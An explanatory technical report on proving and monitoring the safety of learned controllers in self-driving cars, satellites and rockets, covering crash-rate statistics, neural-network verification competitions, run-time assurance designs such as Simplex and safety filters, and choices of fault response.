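The evidence now shows clearly that, on the streets where Waymo operates, its cars have had fewer injury crashes and airbag deployments per mile than human drivers. There is also good evidence of fewer serious-injury crashes, although with only three such crashes the exact size of the reduction is uncertain. The evidence is weaker for some kinds of crash. For example, Waymo had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, while human drivers would have had about 13 over the same distance. That difference could be due to chance.

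It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo's summary combines deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths over that distance would not quite show, at 95% confidence, that Waymo's rate was below the national average. With one death, the rate could still be as high as 1.75 per 100 million miles. The large reduction in serious injuries makes a similar reduction in deaths likely but does not establish it, because rare catastrophic crashes may have different causes.

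Waymo's results can't be transferred to Tesla's robotaxis, which use different sensors and software. US regulators require every operator of an automated driving system (ADS) to report its crashes, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers all the companies that file these reports but can compare only their mix of crash types, because it lacks mileage. Tesla could provide useful evidence with fewer miles than Waymo has driven. About 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough to show that its cars had a lower injury crash rate than human drivers in Waymo's cities. Any miles driven with an employee on board who could stop the car would be evidence about the car and the employee together.

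Crash rates are also a poor measure of how well a car responds to its own faults. Suppose a main steering controller fails once in ten million miles. Waymo's fleet would have had about 27 such failures. Even if the spare controller had taken over every time, under the zero-failure rule it could still fail one time in ten. At that rate, steering faults would cause at most one extra crash per 100 million miles, too few to notice among the 67 injury crashes Waymo's cars have over that distance.

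## Can a learned controller be proved correct?

A mathematical proof can cover a whole range of inputs to a network, including billions that nobody will ever try, while a test shows the network's response to only one. With a proof, engineers would not have to wait for thousands of real failures. They can now prove precise statements about small learned controllers in seconds or minutes, but not yet about a self-driving car's perception software, mainly because nobody can write down exactly what that software should do.

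### The form of the statement

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the usual form of a safety statement about a network:

if x is in the input set, then f(x) is in the output set

Here x is the list of inputs and f(x) is the network's output. For a landing controller, the input set might contain every state in which the rocket leans between 6 and 20 degrees to the left, and the output set might contain every command that pushes it back. An engineer must choose both sets. A program called a verifier then proves the statement, finds a counterexample (an input in the set that gives an output outside the allowed set), or runs out of time.

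### Bounds for a tiny network

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each be anything from 0 to 1. It has two hidden units and one output, y:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

ReLU stands for rectified linear unit. It leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose an output of −0.75 or lower would be unsafe. The simplest verifier uses interval bounds, which means working out the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

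- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too
- x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1
- y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2

These bounds allow y to reach −1, so they don't prove the network safe. But y can never be negative, because it equals 2x₂ when x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and x₁ + x₂ otherwise. The interval calculation gives −1 because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires both inputs to be 0, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 1. In a deep network, each layer combines ranges that are already too wide, so the final bounds can become useless.

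Splitting the input set tightens the bounds. If x₁ is between 0 and 0.5, then h₂ is at most 0.5 and y is at least −0.5. If x₁ is between 0.5 and 1, then h₁ is at least 0.5, h₂ is at most 1, and y is again at least −0.5. Both halves are safe, which completes the proof.

Cutting each of the two input ranges into n equal parts gives n² boxes and a lower bound of −1/n. For n = 10, that is 100 boxes and a bound of −0.1. With nine inputs, the same division would give a billion boxes, so practical verifiers split only the boxes they haven't yet settled.

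Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Instead of a fixed maximum of 1 for h₂, a verifier can use a sloping line, (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which is never below h₂ on this input set. Then:

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5 ≥ −0.5

This gives the same bound as the split, but in one pass, because the formula still contains the inputs that the two units share. The widely used CROWN method works this way.

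A verifier can split on the units instead of the inputs. Here h₁ always equals x₁ + x₂, so only h₂ needs two cases, one where it is zero and one where it isn't. Checking both cases proves that y is never negative, which no finite number of interval boxes could do. But a network with 300 such units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

### From ACAS Xu to current verifiers

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and its neural-network version has become a standard test for verifiers. That version consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs that describe the aircraft, 300 hidden units in six layers, and five outputs, one for each possible turn advisory. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with a verifier called Reluplex. The early runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

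*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how current tools handled the same problem. The competition included 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools answered them all, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Not counting start-up time, the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of the proofs and 12.9 seconds for one of the harder ones. Faster hardware explains some of the improvement, since all three tools had a graphics processor.

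Splitting made a large difference. A deliberately simple entry, which used CROWN-style bounds without any splitting, managed only 54 of the 139 proofs.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams in 2025, and the competition grew to eleven in 2026. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 problems.

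| Problem | Parameters per network | Questions | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Distance to a vehicle in a generated image | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
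| General image classification (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network in the table was not the hardest to verify, because difficulty also depends on how many inputs the statement covers, how the network was trained, and whether the statement is true. For the traffic-sign networks, the tools had to determine whether a network would still recognise a sign if every pixel could change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units. No tool proved this for any image, although two of the three networks recognised more than 95% of ordinary German test images. For a car, the 36 counterexamples are more useful than a high average accuracy, because each is a specific image that engineers can examine.

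### A rocket-landing network

The nearest thing to a learned rocket controller in this field is a research network, separate from SpaceX's flight software, that lands a simulated Falcon 9 first stage. It has five hidden layers of 20 units each. Six of its nine inputs are the rocket's horizontal and vertical position, its two velocities, its tilt and its rate of rotation. The other three are the network's previous commands. Its three outputs set the main engine's thrust, the engine's angle, and the thrust of small nitrogen jets on the sides.

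*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked two properties, one for each direction of tilt. Both cover tilts of 6 to 20 degrees, with restrictions on the rotation and the previous commands. In all these states, either the engine angle or the side thrust must have the sign that counters the tilt.

Li and colleagues calculated how likely the network is to obey the property when its inputs follow a bell curve, rather than seeking a yes-or-no answer. Their program samples inputs to find roughly where behaviour changes from safe to unsafe, divides the input space into boxes along that boundary, and checks each box with CROWN. If the program proves that boxes containing 90% of the probability are safe and boxes containing 2% are unsafe, the remaining 8% is undecided, so the true probability of safe behaviour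 lies between 90% and 98%.

The next table compares their method with ProbStar, an earlier tool. Both ran in parallel, though ProbStar could use only ordinary processors.

| Network and property | Undecided, new method | Time | Undecided, ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 0, first property | 65% | 34 s | 72% | 141 s |
| Network 0, second property | 27% | 24 s | 83% | 225 s |
| Network 1, first property | 23% | 19 s | 55% | 225 s |
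| Network 1, second property | 8% | 13 s | 36% | 117 s |

The new method is faster and more precise, but none of these results would justify flying the network. Even in the best case, the network might break the rule 8% of the time. The network may still be safe in the undecided boxes, and a longer run should reduce these figures, since the program stopped splitting any box with less than 0.1% of the probability. In the worst case, that left at least 650 boxes undecided. On nine ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, the same method left 1.5% to 7.6% undecided after 47 to 386 seconds.

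The bell curve is a weak assumption for fault response. It may describe ordinary sensor noise well, but a stuck sensor can keep sending a value that has almost no probability under the curve.

### From one command to a whole trajectory

The rocket property is also too weak to guarantee a landing. A network could obey it by firing the correct jet so gently that the rocket still tips over. To rule this out, engineers have to combine the network with equations for the vehicle's motion, a method known as closed-loop reachability. It works in rounds:

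1. Start with a set of possible vehicle states.
2. Calculate bounds on the commands that the network could give in those states.
3. Use the equations of motion to bound the states that the vehicle could reach before the next command.
4. Repeat with the new set of states.

If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for the period covered, provided that the equations are right.

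*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition in which four tools tackled 12 problems of this kind. In one, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's speed. The car travels at about 30 m/s, between 79 and 100 metres behind another car, which suddenly slows down. The verifier must prove that for five seconds the gap never falls below 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds (52 metres in total at 30 m/s). The network gives a new command every 0.1 seconds, so the proof must cover 50 successive commands.

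Small errors in the bounds can compound over 50 rounds. Suppose the possible states form a square on a graph, and each round turns the square by 45 degrees without enlarging it. A verifier that can store only upright squares has to enclose the tilted square in an upright one 1.41 times as wide. It then treats every state in the larger square as possible and repeats the process. After ten rounds, its square is 32 times too wide, and after 50 rounds, about 34 million times too wide.

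The competing tools limit this growth by using more flexible shapes, or by keeping formulas that link each later state to the starting state. They can also split the starting set, as in the tiny network example, but each piece then needs its own 50 rounds.

The model must also represent the timing correctly. One of the four tools, immrax, can only handle a controller that updates continuously, so the model it checks differs slightly from a car that receives a command every 0.1 seconds.

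### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can prove safety for an unlimited time without following the trajectory. It is a formula, B, that assigns a number to every state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions:

- B is zero or more in every starting state
- B is negative in every unsafe state
- wherever B is zero or more, the controller never lets it fall fast enough to drop below zero

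If all three hold, the vehicle can never reach an unsafe state.

The earlier example of a car approaching a stationary lorry has a simple certificate, if we ignore the delay before the brakes act:

B = (gap to the lorry) − v²/16

The second term is the stopping distance at a deceleration of 8 m/s², which is 56.25 metres at 30 m/s. With a gap of 60 metres, B is 3.75. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant. The proof must then show that the network always brakes at least this hard by the time B reaches zero.

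For more complicated vehicles, researchers often train a second network to act as B. A verifier searches for states that violate the conditions, and the training program adds them to the training data. This continues until the verifier finds a proof or time runs out. The proof doesn't follow the vehicle round by round, so errors can't build up, but the verifier has to cover every state the vehicle might be in. A grid with 100 points for each quantity has 10,000 points for the car's gap and speed, but would have a billion billion for the nine inputs of the rocket network. The certificates in the 2026 competition described systems with only two to six quantities. Henzinger and colleagues therefore suggest checking, while the vehicle is running, only the states it is about to reach.

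### Pedestrians, weak brakes and large networks

Engineers can put the distance to a lorry in a formula because it is a number, but they have no formula that defines a pedestrian. Researchers therefore usually try to prove robustness instead, meaning that the network's answer for a particular photograph stays the same when the pixels change slightly. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, object that the size of the change is arbitrary and that nobody can list all the photographs a car will take. A network could also pass a robustness check while being wrong, for example if it mistakes a pedestrian for a litter bin in the original photograph and in every slightly changed version.

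The permitted changes can be extremely small. In one of the 2026 problems, α,β-CROWN proved in 93 of 100 cases that a network would still recognise an object after camera movements on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

One reply is to describe the scene with a few numbers instead of pixels. In the generated-image problem, the first part of the network, the generator, draws a road scene from a distance and four other numbers, and the second part estimates the distance to the vehicle in that picture. The estimate must be close to the input distance, which is a precise requirement. This is an improvement, and it exposed 12 failures in 21 questions. But the proofs apply only to pictures the generator can draw, at no more than 64 by 64 pixels. If it never draws a pedestrian half hidden by a van, for example, the proofs don't cover that case.

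Closed-loop proofs have a similar weakness, because they rely on a model of the vehicle and a fault can make that model wrong. If a brake fault limits the example car's braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 112.5 metres to stop from 30 m/s, and the certificate is no longer valid. Engineers can prove safety for the weaker brakes instead, but the car must then always leave twice as much stopping distance as before. This may be reasonable for a known fault, but it doesn't help with behaviour missing from the model, such as the InnoCube satellite's wheels failing to respond near zero speed.

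Larger networks are also harder to verify. In the worst case, the time needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of units, and Manino and colleagues write that networks with more than a few million units remain a challenge. The competition included an object detector but kept it manageable by using a greatly reduced network and images of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN answered 66 of the 72 questions about this detector.

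Developers can instead train a network so that it is easier to verify, but they may have to accept lower accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained this way. The classifiers labeled only about 57% of the unaltered test images correctly, and the verifier could guarantee a correct answer for only about 35% when each pixel could change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. These methods are therefore much better suited to a small controller that receives a few measurements than to a network that interprets camera images.

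### The floating-point gap

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, which can have unlimited decimal places. A vehicle's computer rounds the result of each operation, usually to about seven significant digits. Manino and colleagues show the difference with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in their hidden units:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

In exact arithmetic, the formula's output always rises with x. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a slightly larger input of about 15.000003 gives a smaller output of about 0.93749994. So proving that the formula's output never falls as x rises does not prove the same for the program.

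An error this small hardly matters if the proof has a wide safety margin, such as two metres between the car and an obstacle. But rounding errors can build up over many operations, and Manino and colleagues report that the accumulated error is large enough to invalidate many existing proofs. The result also depends on the order of the additions, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two chips.

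Ladner and colleagues allowed for rounding when they judged counterexamples. A tool receives full points if its counterexample misses the output limit by no more than 0.0001, but such a near miss doesn't count against another tool's proof. On an adaptive cruise control problem with 50 questions, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. Because 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one question received both a proof and a counterexample, and the judges penalised neither.

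The most direct solution is to verify the program that will run in the vehicle. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers returned a correct result for 11%, a wrong result for 3% and no result for the rest. They have improved over the years, but they aren't yet reliable enough to check even a modest controller. For now, a better option is a verifier that adds the worst possible rounding error to its bounds. The competition tool PyRAT can do this on ordinary processors.

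Verifiers can contain bugs as well. Even α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer in 2026, on a problem designed with hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, a tool built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second overall with no recorded errors. But a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. In one set of 200 questions, a lower-ranked tool reported proofs of all 200 statements, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody could tell from the competition whether the other 77 proofs were sound. The organisers eventually want to make each tool write out its proof so that a separate program can check it.

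## Can a simple monitor guard a learned controller?

Engineers don't have to prove a driving network safe if a simpler system can overrule it in time. This arrangement, called run-time assurance, lets them verify a monitor and a backup controller that are small enough to check, instead of a network that may have millions of parameters. The monitor needs correct information about the world, and it has to act early.

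### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the best-known form of run-time assurance, called Simplex. It consists of:

- an untrusted controller, which performs well but comes with no guarantee
- a backup controller, which is simple enough to verify
- a monitor, which checks the state of the vehicle
- a switching rule, which determines when the backup takes over

According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment and to replace running control software. A neural network can serve as the new controller because the backup works the same way whichever controller it replaces. However, engineers have to design a switching rule for each system. The InnoCube satellite's Safety Cage had about the simplest rule possible, a limit on turning speed, and its backup was to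 do nothing.

### When the backup has to take over

The monitor must switch while the backup can still keep the vehicle safe. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary object at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its backup brakes at 6 m/s², and 0.3 seconds pass between the monitor's decision and the start of braking. The car needs:

20 × 0.3 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 6 + 33.3 = 39.3 metres

If the backup takes over at 35 metres, the car will hit the object at about 26 km/h, but a monitor that checked only for collisions would detect nothing wrong at that point. The rule therefore has to test whether the backup could still stop the car. This rule is the barrier certificate from the previous section with the delay added.

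The calculation depends on tyre grip. The next table shows what happens if engineers set the monitor for 6 m/s² and the road allows less.

| Braking the road allows | Backup must take over by | Impact speed if it takes over at 39.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 39.3 m | No impact |
| 5 m/s² | 46 m | 29 km/h |
| 4 m/s² | 56 m | 42 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | 72.7 m | 51 km/h |
| 2 m/s² | 106 m | 59 km/h |

A brake fault has the same effect as a slippery road. Simplex normally depends on the backup's equipment working, so a fault that weakens the brakes can defeat both the network and its guard at once.

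Errors in measuring distance matter less in this example. If the sensor reads 3 metres too far, the car hits the object at about 22 km/h. Engineers can prevent this by adding 3 metres to the switching distance. They also have to allow for what the network might do during the delay. If it accelerates the car at 3 m/s² for those 0.3 seconds, the car needs 42.5 metres to stop instead of 39.3.

Assuming the worst about everything makes the monitor interfere with normal driving. Suppose engineers set it to assume that the car can brake at only 3 m/s² and that the measured distance may be wrong by 3 metres. On a dry road, the network brakes gently at 2 m/s² and would stop 2 metres behind a queue of cars. When the car is 10 metres from the queue and has slowed to about 20 km/h, the monitor calculates that the backup has no margin left, and it brakes hard. It would do this at every such queue, and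 the driver behind might not expect it.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that Simplex can give the untrusted controller only as much freedom as engineers can certify for the backup. Their design for mobile robots has several backup controllers and calculates, while the robot is moving, the states from which each one can recover in the current conditions. It kept the robot safe when they injected faults, and it also guarded a network trained to imitate another controller. A car could similarly switch to its backup at about 39 metres on a dry road and 73 metres on a wet one. That would prevent many needless stops, but the car would then depend on its estimate of the road's grip.

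### Filters that change the command

A safety filter doesn't replace the network's command with the backup's. It looks for the closest command that satisfies the safety limits:

minimise the difference between (actual command) and (network's command), while obeying every limit

For the car, let h be the gap minus the stopping distance, ignoring the 0.3-second delay to keep the arithmetic short. A common type of filter limits how fast h may shrink, and the limit becomes tighter as h approaches zero. If h may shrink by no more than h metres per second, then at 20 m/s the filter allows the following:

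| Gap | h | What the network may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | Accelerate at up to 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | Brake at 1 m/s² or harder |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | Brake at 4 m/s² or harder |
| 33.3 m | 0 | Brake at 6 m/s² or harder |

A switching monitor would not override the network until the last row, when it would brake at the full 6 m/s². The filter intervenes earlier but more gently, and changes nothing if the network is already braking hard enough.

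Filters can also enforce many limits at once, whereas a switching monitor generally handles one or a few. But Jäger and colleagues note that a filter must repeatedly solve an optimisation problem while the vehicle moves, and that its commands can chatter, or flip rapidly back and forth. Some limits don't suit filters at all. The US Air Force's Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space programme (STARS) used a filter for most of its satellite constraints and a switch for others, such as total fuel.

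### Mobileye's rules for other drivers

The stationary object is an easy case because nobody has to predict what it will do. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published a set of rules for traffic in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its rule for following another car is:

safe gap = (distance covered during the response time) + (rear car's stopping distance) − (front car's stopping distance)

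The rule assumes that the rear car accelerates as hard as it can during its response time and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate, while the front car brakes as hard as it reasonably could. With the figures used above, the safe gap to a stationary object is again 42.5 metres. If the front car is also travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop, so the safe gap falls to 17.5 metres.

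That reduction makes dense traffic possible, but 17.5 metres is far too little if the front car hits a wall and stops almost at once. RSS allows this risk because it is designed to keep a car from causing crashes, which is a weaker guarantee than keeping it out of all crashes. Further rules cover sideways gaps, right of way and blocked views.

RSS defines danger and the proper response to it, so it can serve as the rule inside a switching monitor or as a limit inside a filter. It doesn't help a car that has failed to detect the vehicle in front.

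### Satellites, drones and flight processors

The STARS programme tested these ideas on a task in which one small satellite inspects another. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, describe a 12-kilogram satellite whose thrusters produce up to 1 newton along each axis. One limit caps its closing speed based on the distance left to stop, as in the car example. With a deceleration of 0.083 m/s², the satellite needs about 6 metres to stop from 1 m/s. Other limits keep it from drifting too far away or moving too fast.

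Hobbs and colleagues list another constraint for the programme that matters particularly for faults. If the satellite loses power or its thrusters, its natural motion must keep it from hitting the other satellite for an extended time, so it stays safe even if the backup can't act. A car has no real equivalent, since one that loses its brakes keeps rolling towards whatever is ahead.

The team measured how long the calculations take, because processors that can withstand radiation are often years behind ordinary ones. It tested three kinds of filter:

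- The explicit filter uses a safe region that engineers have worked out in advance.
- The implicit filter simulates the backup manoeuvre 20 seconds ahead at every decision, in either 20 steps or 2.
- The discrete filter predicts the satellite's next state and searches for a command that keeps it safe, which requires a slower type of solver.

| Filter | Typical time, radiation-tolerant board | Longest time, same board | Longest time, ordinary boards |
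|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms | 148 ms |
| Implicit, 20 steps | 5.5 ms | 9.2 ms | 64 ms |
| Implicit, 2 steps | 0.5 ms | 0.8 ms | 543 ms |
| Discrete | 4 to 15 ms | 60,000 ms (cut off) | 579 ms |

The radiation-tolerant board looks faster partly because it ran C++, while the three ordinary boards ran Python. The neural network controller, with two hidden layers of 256 units, never took more than 0.16 milliseconds on the radiation-tolerant board, so the monitor usually took longer than the controller.

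Dunlap and colleagues estimate that the satellite needs at most ten commands per second, which allows 100 milliseconds for each, and conclude that every filter except the discrete one is fast enough. Their measurements support this by a wide margin on the radiation-tolerant board, but not fully on the ordinary boards. The explicit filter's 148 milliseconds exceeded the limit, though the spread of the results suggests that only one run in 1,000 was that slow. The 543 milliseconds may be a mislabelled result, since that whole set of times closely resembles the discrete filter's on the same board, and the other two boards never took more than 19 milliseconds. The measurements also don't match Hobbs and colleagues' summary that most configurations stayed well below 2 milliseconds on both kinds of processor.

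In 148 milliseconds, a satellite closing at 1 m/s moves only 15 centimetres, so one late command hardly matters, but a car at 20 m/s moves 3 metres. The slow run also came from a set of states that might already have been unsafe. On the same board, the longest run from a state known to be safe took 4.9 milliseconds, so tests that start only from safe states can make a filter look faster than it is. Nobody in the programme had yet timed the filters on radiation-hardened processors, which are usually the slowest kind.

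The programme's aircraft tests used drones that moved as satellites would. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes flying the network and its filter on these drones. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system stayed on task and within its limits despite disturbances. This is evidence that the filter tolerates real measurement noise, although the orbital motion was simulated. In another test, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a person with a joystick acted as the untrusted controller, and the filter kept a sensor from pointing into a forbidden cone.

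### When the monitor receives the same wrong data

All the calculations so far start from a measured distance. A monitor that relies on the network's perception software will miss any obstacle that the software misses, and Waymo's validation layer might have this problem. This is the main objection to run-time assurance for cars, and better switching rules can't overcome it.

One reply is to give the monitor its own detector. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, proposed one that uses lidar (laser scanning) and conventional geometry instead of a neural network. It doesn't have to decide whether an object is a pedestrian or a lorry, only whether something is there. It is guaranteed to detect an object at distance x if the object's height is at least

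k × x + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, the guarantee covers an object half a metre tall once it is within 40 metres. A car at 20 m/s needs 39.3 metres to stop, so that is about its maximum safe speed. For an object 30 centimetres tall, the guaranteed distance is 20 metres and the maximum speed falls to about 50 km/h.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested this monitor in a driving simulator. To reproduce a complete failure to detect an obstacle, they recorded a driving network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran two experiments ten times each, one with the obstacle in the car's lane and one with a harmless obstacle close to the lane.

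| Guard | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every run | 10 of 10 |
| Simple monitor | None | 1 of 10 |
| Monitor with lane information | None | 7 of 10 |

The simple monitor prevented every collision, but it also stopped the car in nine out of ten runs where there was no danger. Bansal and colleagues reduced these needless stops by giving the monitor the network's estimate of where the lanes are. If the obstacle is in the next lane, the car eases off the accelerator instead of braking. The routes the car completed still took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5.

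Safety standards normally forbid a monitor from using unverified output like this. Bansal and colleagues argue that it is acceptable if the obstacle detector and the lane detector don't depend on each other, because a missed obstacle then leaves the lane information intact. They admit that the risk rises if both fail. Suppose a lane fault alone makes the car unsafe 20% of the time, a missed obstacle does so 50% of the time without a monitor, and bad lane data disables the lane-aware monitor half the time. When both detectors fail, the chance of unsafe behaviour is 20% with the simple monitor, 40% with the lane-aware monitor and 60% with no monitor.

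The argument therefore depends heavily on how often both detectors fail together, and it is weaker than it looks because both are outputs of one end-to-end network that uses the same cameras and lidar. Neither detector takes the other's answer as an input, but glare or a dirty lens could spoil both. This is the same common-cause problem that dominated the abort-trigger calculation. The monitor also shares its lidar with the network. The proof assumes that all sensors work, so it doesn't cover many of the faults that a car has to survive.

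The guarantee also assumes that obstacles stand still. It applies to those moving away too, but it would not have covered the woman crossing the road in Tempe. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, so the case for this monitor depends more on the geometry than on the simulations.

To stop the car less often, the monitor may need to share information as well as receive it. In a separate simulation, Bansal and colleagues passed the location of the missed obstacle to the planner, which could then change lanes before the monitor had to brake. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) raises the related concern that most monitors check for collisions and road boundaries but not whether the car can still finish its trip. Stopping can also be unsafe, depending on where the car is.

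### Uncertain and unfamiliar inputs

Perception software can also report how uncertain its outputs are. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each output carry an error estimate and the conditions under which it is reliable, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. The monitor can then use the shortest distance in the range. If the object is estimated to be 45 metres away, give or take 3, the monitor uses 42 metres and the car in the example can continue. If the error grows to 8 metres, the monitor uses 37 metres and the backup must already have taken over.

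This makes the monitor cautious only when the data are poor, which is better than a fixed margin. But the error estimate can also be wrong. A range that contains the true distance 95% of the time misses it once in 20 measurements, or about once every two seconds at ten measurements per second. And if the network misses the object entirely, it produces neither a distance nor a range. Bansal and colleagues make the general point that such estimates can flag doubtful outputs but can't guarantee safety.

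Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs unlike those in the training data. It can warn engineers that a network is in unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't determine whether the network's output is wrong. A network may handle an unusual-looking street correctly yet miss a pedestrian on an ordinary one.

Hobbs and colleagues tried a monitor of this kind, called BetterNet, on data from the small satellite that had to point at a target while avoiding the Sun. BetterNet is a statistical model of the activity inside the neural network, fitted to simulations. It predicts how well the network will meet its requirements and scores how unusual the situation is. On the flight data, predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds. At about 1,250 seconds, the satellite stopped meeting its requirement to point within 30 degrees of the target.

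A warning of nearly six minutes is impressive, but this was one event, with no count of false alarms. Turning away from the Sun was also the right response, so the monitor had predicted a sensible compromise rather than a fault. The score for unusual situations correctly stayed low throughout because the simulations had included similar cases, so the flight didn't test whether the monitor can detect something new. Hobbs and colleagues left the performance of the satellite's safety guardrails to a later paper. Much of the warning time probably came from the Sun's slow, predictable approach, and a car whose camera freezes halfway round a bend would get no comparable warning.

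## What should the vehicle do once a fault is detected?

Most of the car monitors in the previous section used braking as their backup action. Braking is a good response for a car approaching a stationary lorry, but a poor one for a car on a railway crossing, and a climbing rocket can't brake. Engineers therefore have to choose a response for each kind of fault in advance, and every response depends on some part of the system still working.

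| Response | What it depends on | In a car | In a rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with reduced performance | The remaining equipment is good enough | Drive slowly after losing a camera | Fly on with one engine out |
| Switch to a spare channel | The spare doesn't have the same fault | Use the second steering controller | Use the second navigation unit |
| Restart | The fault clears, and the vehicle can wait | Restart a frozen computer while parked | Seldom possible during ascent |
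| Stop | Stopping here is safe | Park on the hard shoulder | Shut down the engines before liftoff |
| Divert | Enough control and fuel to get there | Leave at the next exit | Land a booster offshore |
| Escape | Enough time to get clear | Passengers get out once the car has stopped | The crew capsule leaves the rocket |
| Destroy | The debris will miss people | Never | Flight termination |

### When a stop makes things worse

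An automated car that can't continue its trip tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. "Minimal" only means that the risk is lower than in the alternatives. A car on the hard shoulder and a car stopped in a motorway lane may both have reached the best state available, but the second is in much more danger.

Suppose a faulty car stops in its lane just beyond the crest of a hill, and a driver approaching from behind at 30 m/s first sees it from 80 metres away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², stopping takes 120 metres, so the driver hits the stationary car at about 79 km/h. If the faulty car had kept moving at 10 m/s, the driver would have needed a gap of only 63 metres to slow to its speed and avoid hitting it. A car with working steering and brakes may therefore be safer driving slowly to the next exit than stopping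 at once.

A car that responds to a fault by stopping still needs steering and brakes until it comes to rest. Engineers make these functions fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault, perhaps at reduced performance. Slowing gently from 30 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 15 seconds and 225 metres. If the spare steering controller fails once in 10,000 hours on average, the chance that it fails during those 15 seconds is about one in 2.4 million. If the car instead finishes a two-hour trip on the spare, the chance is one in 5,000. A car that has lost its main controller should therefore stop soon, even if it is still driving perfectly.

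Continuing is also dangerous if the car doesn't change its behaviour enough. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. According to International Business Times' *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026), the software could recognise a flooded road and slow the car, but on faster roads it still allowed the car to drive into the water. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a permanent fix. Better detection would not have helped, because the software had already recognised the hazard but responded too weakly.

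### A rocket can stop only on the pad

Until a rocket leaves the ground, it can safely abort its launch. In July 2026, automatic safety features halted a Starship launch just as the first-stage engines began to fire, leaving the rocket upright and intact, according to Scientific American's *Unlucky number 13?*. Some of the 33 engines had failed to ignite. SpaceX replaced six of them and launched the rocket the following week (Fortune, 2026).

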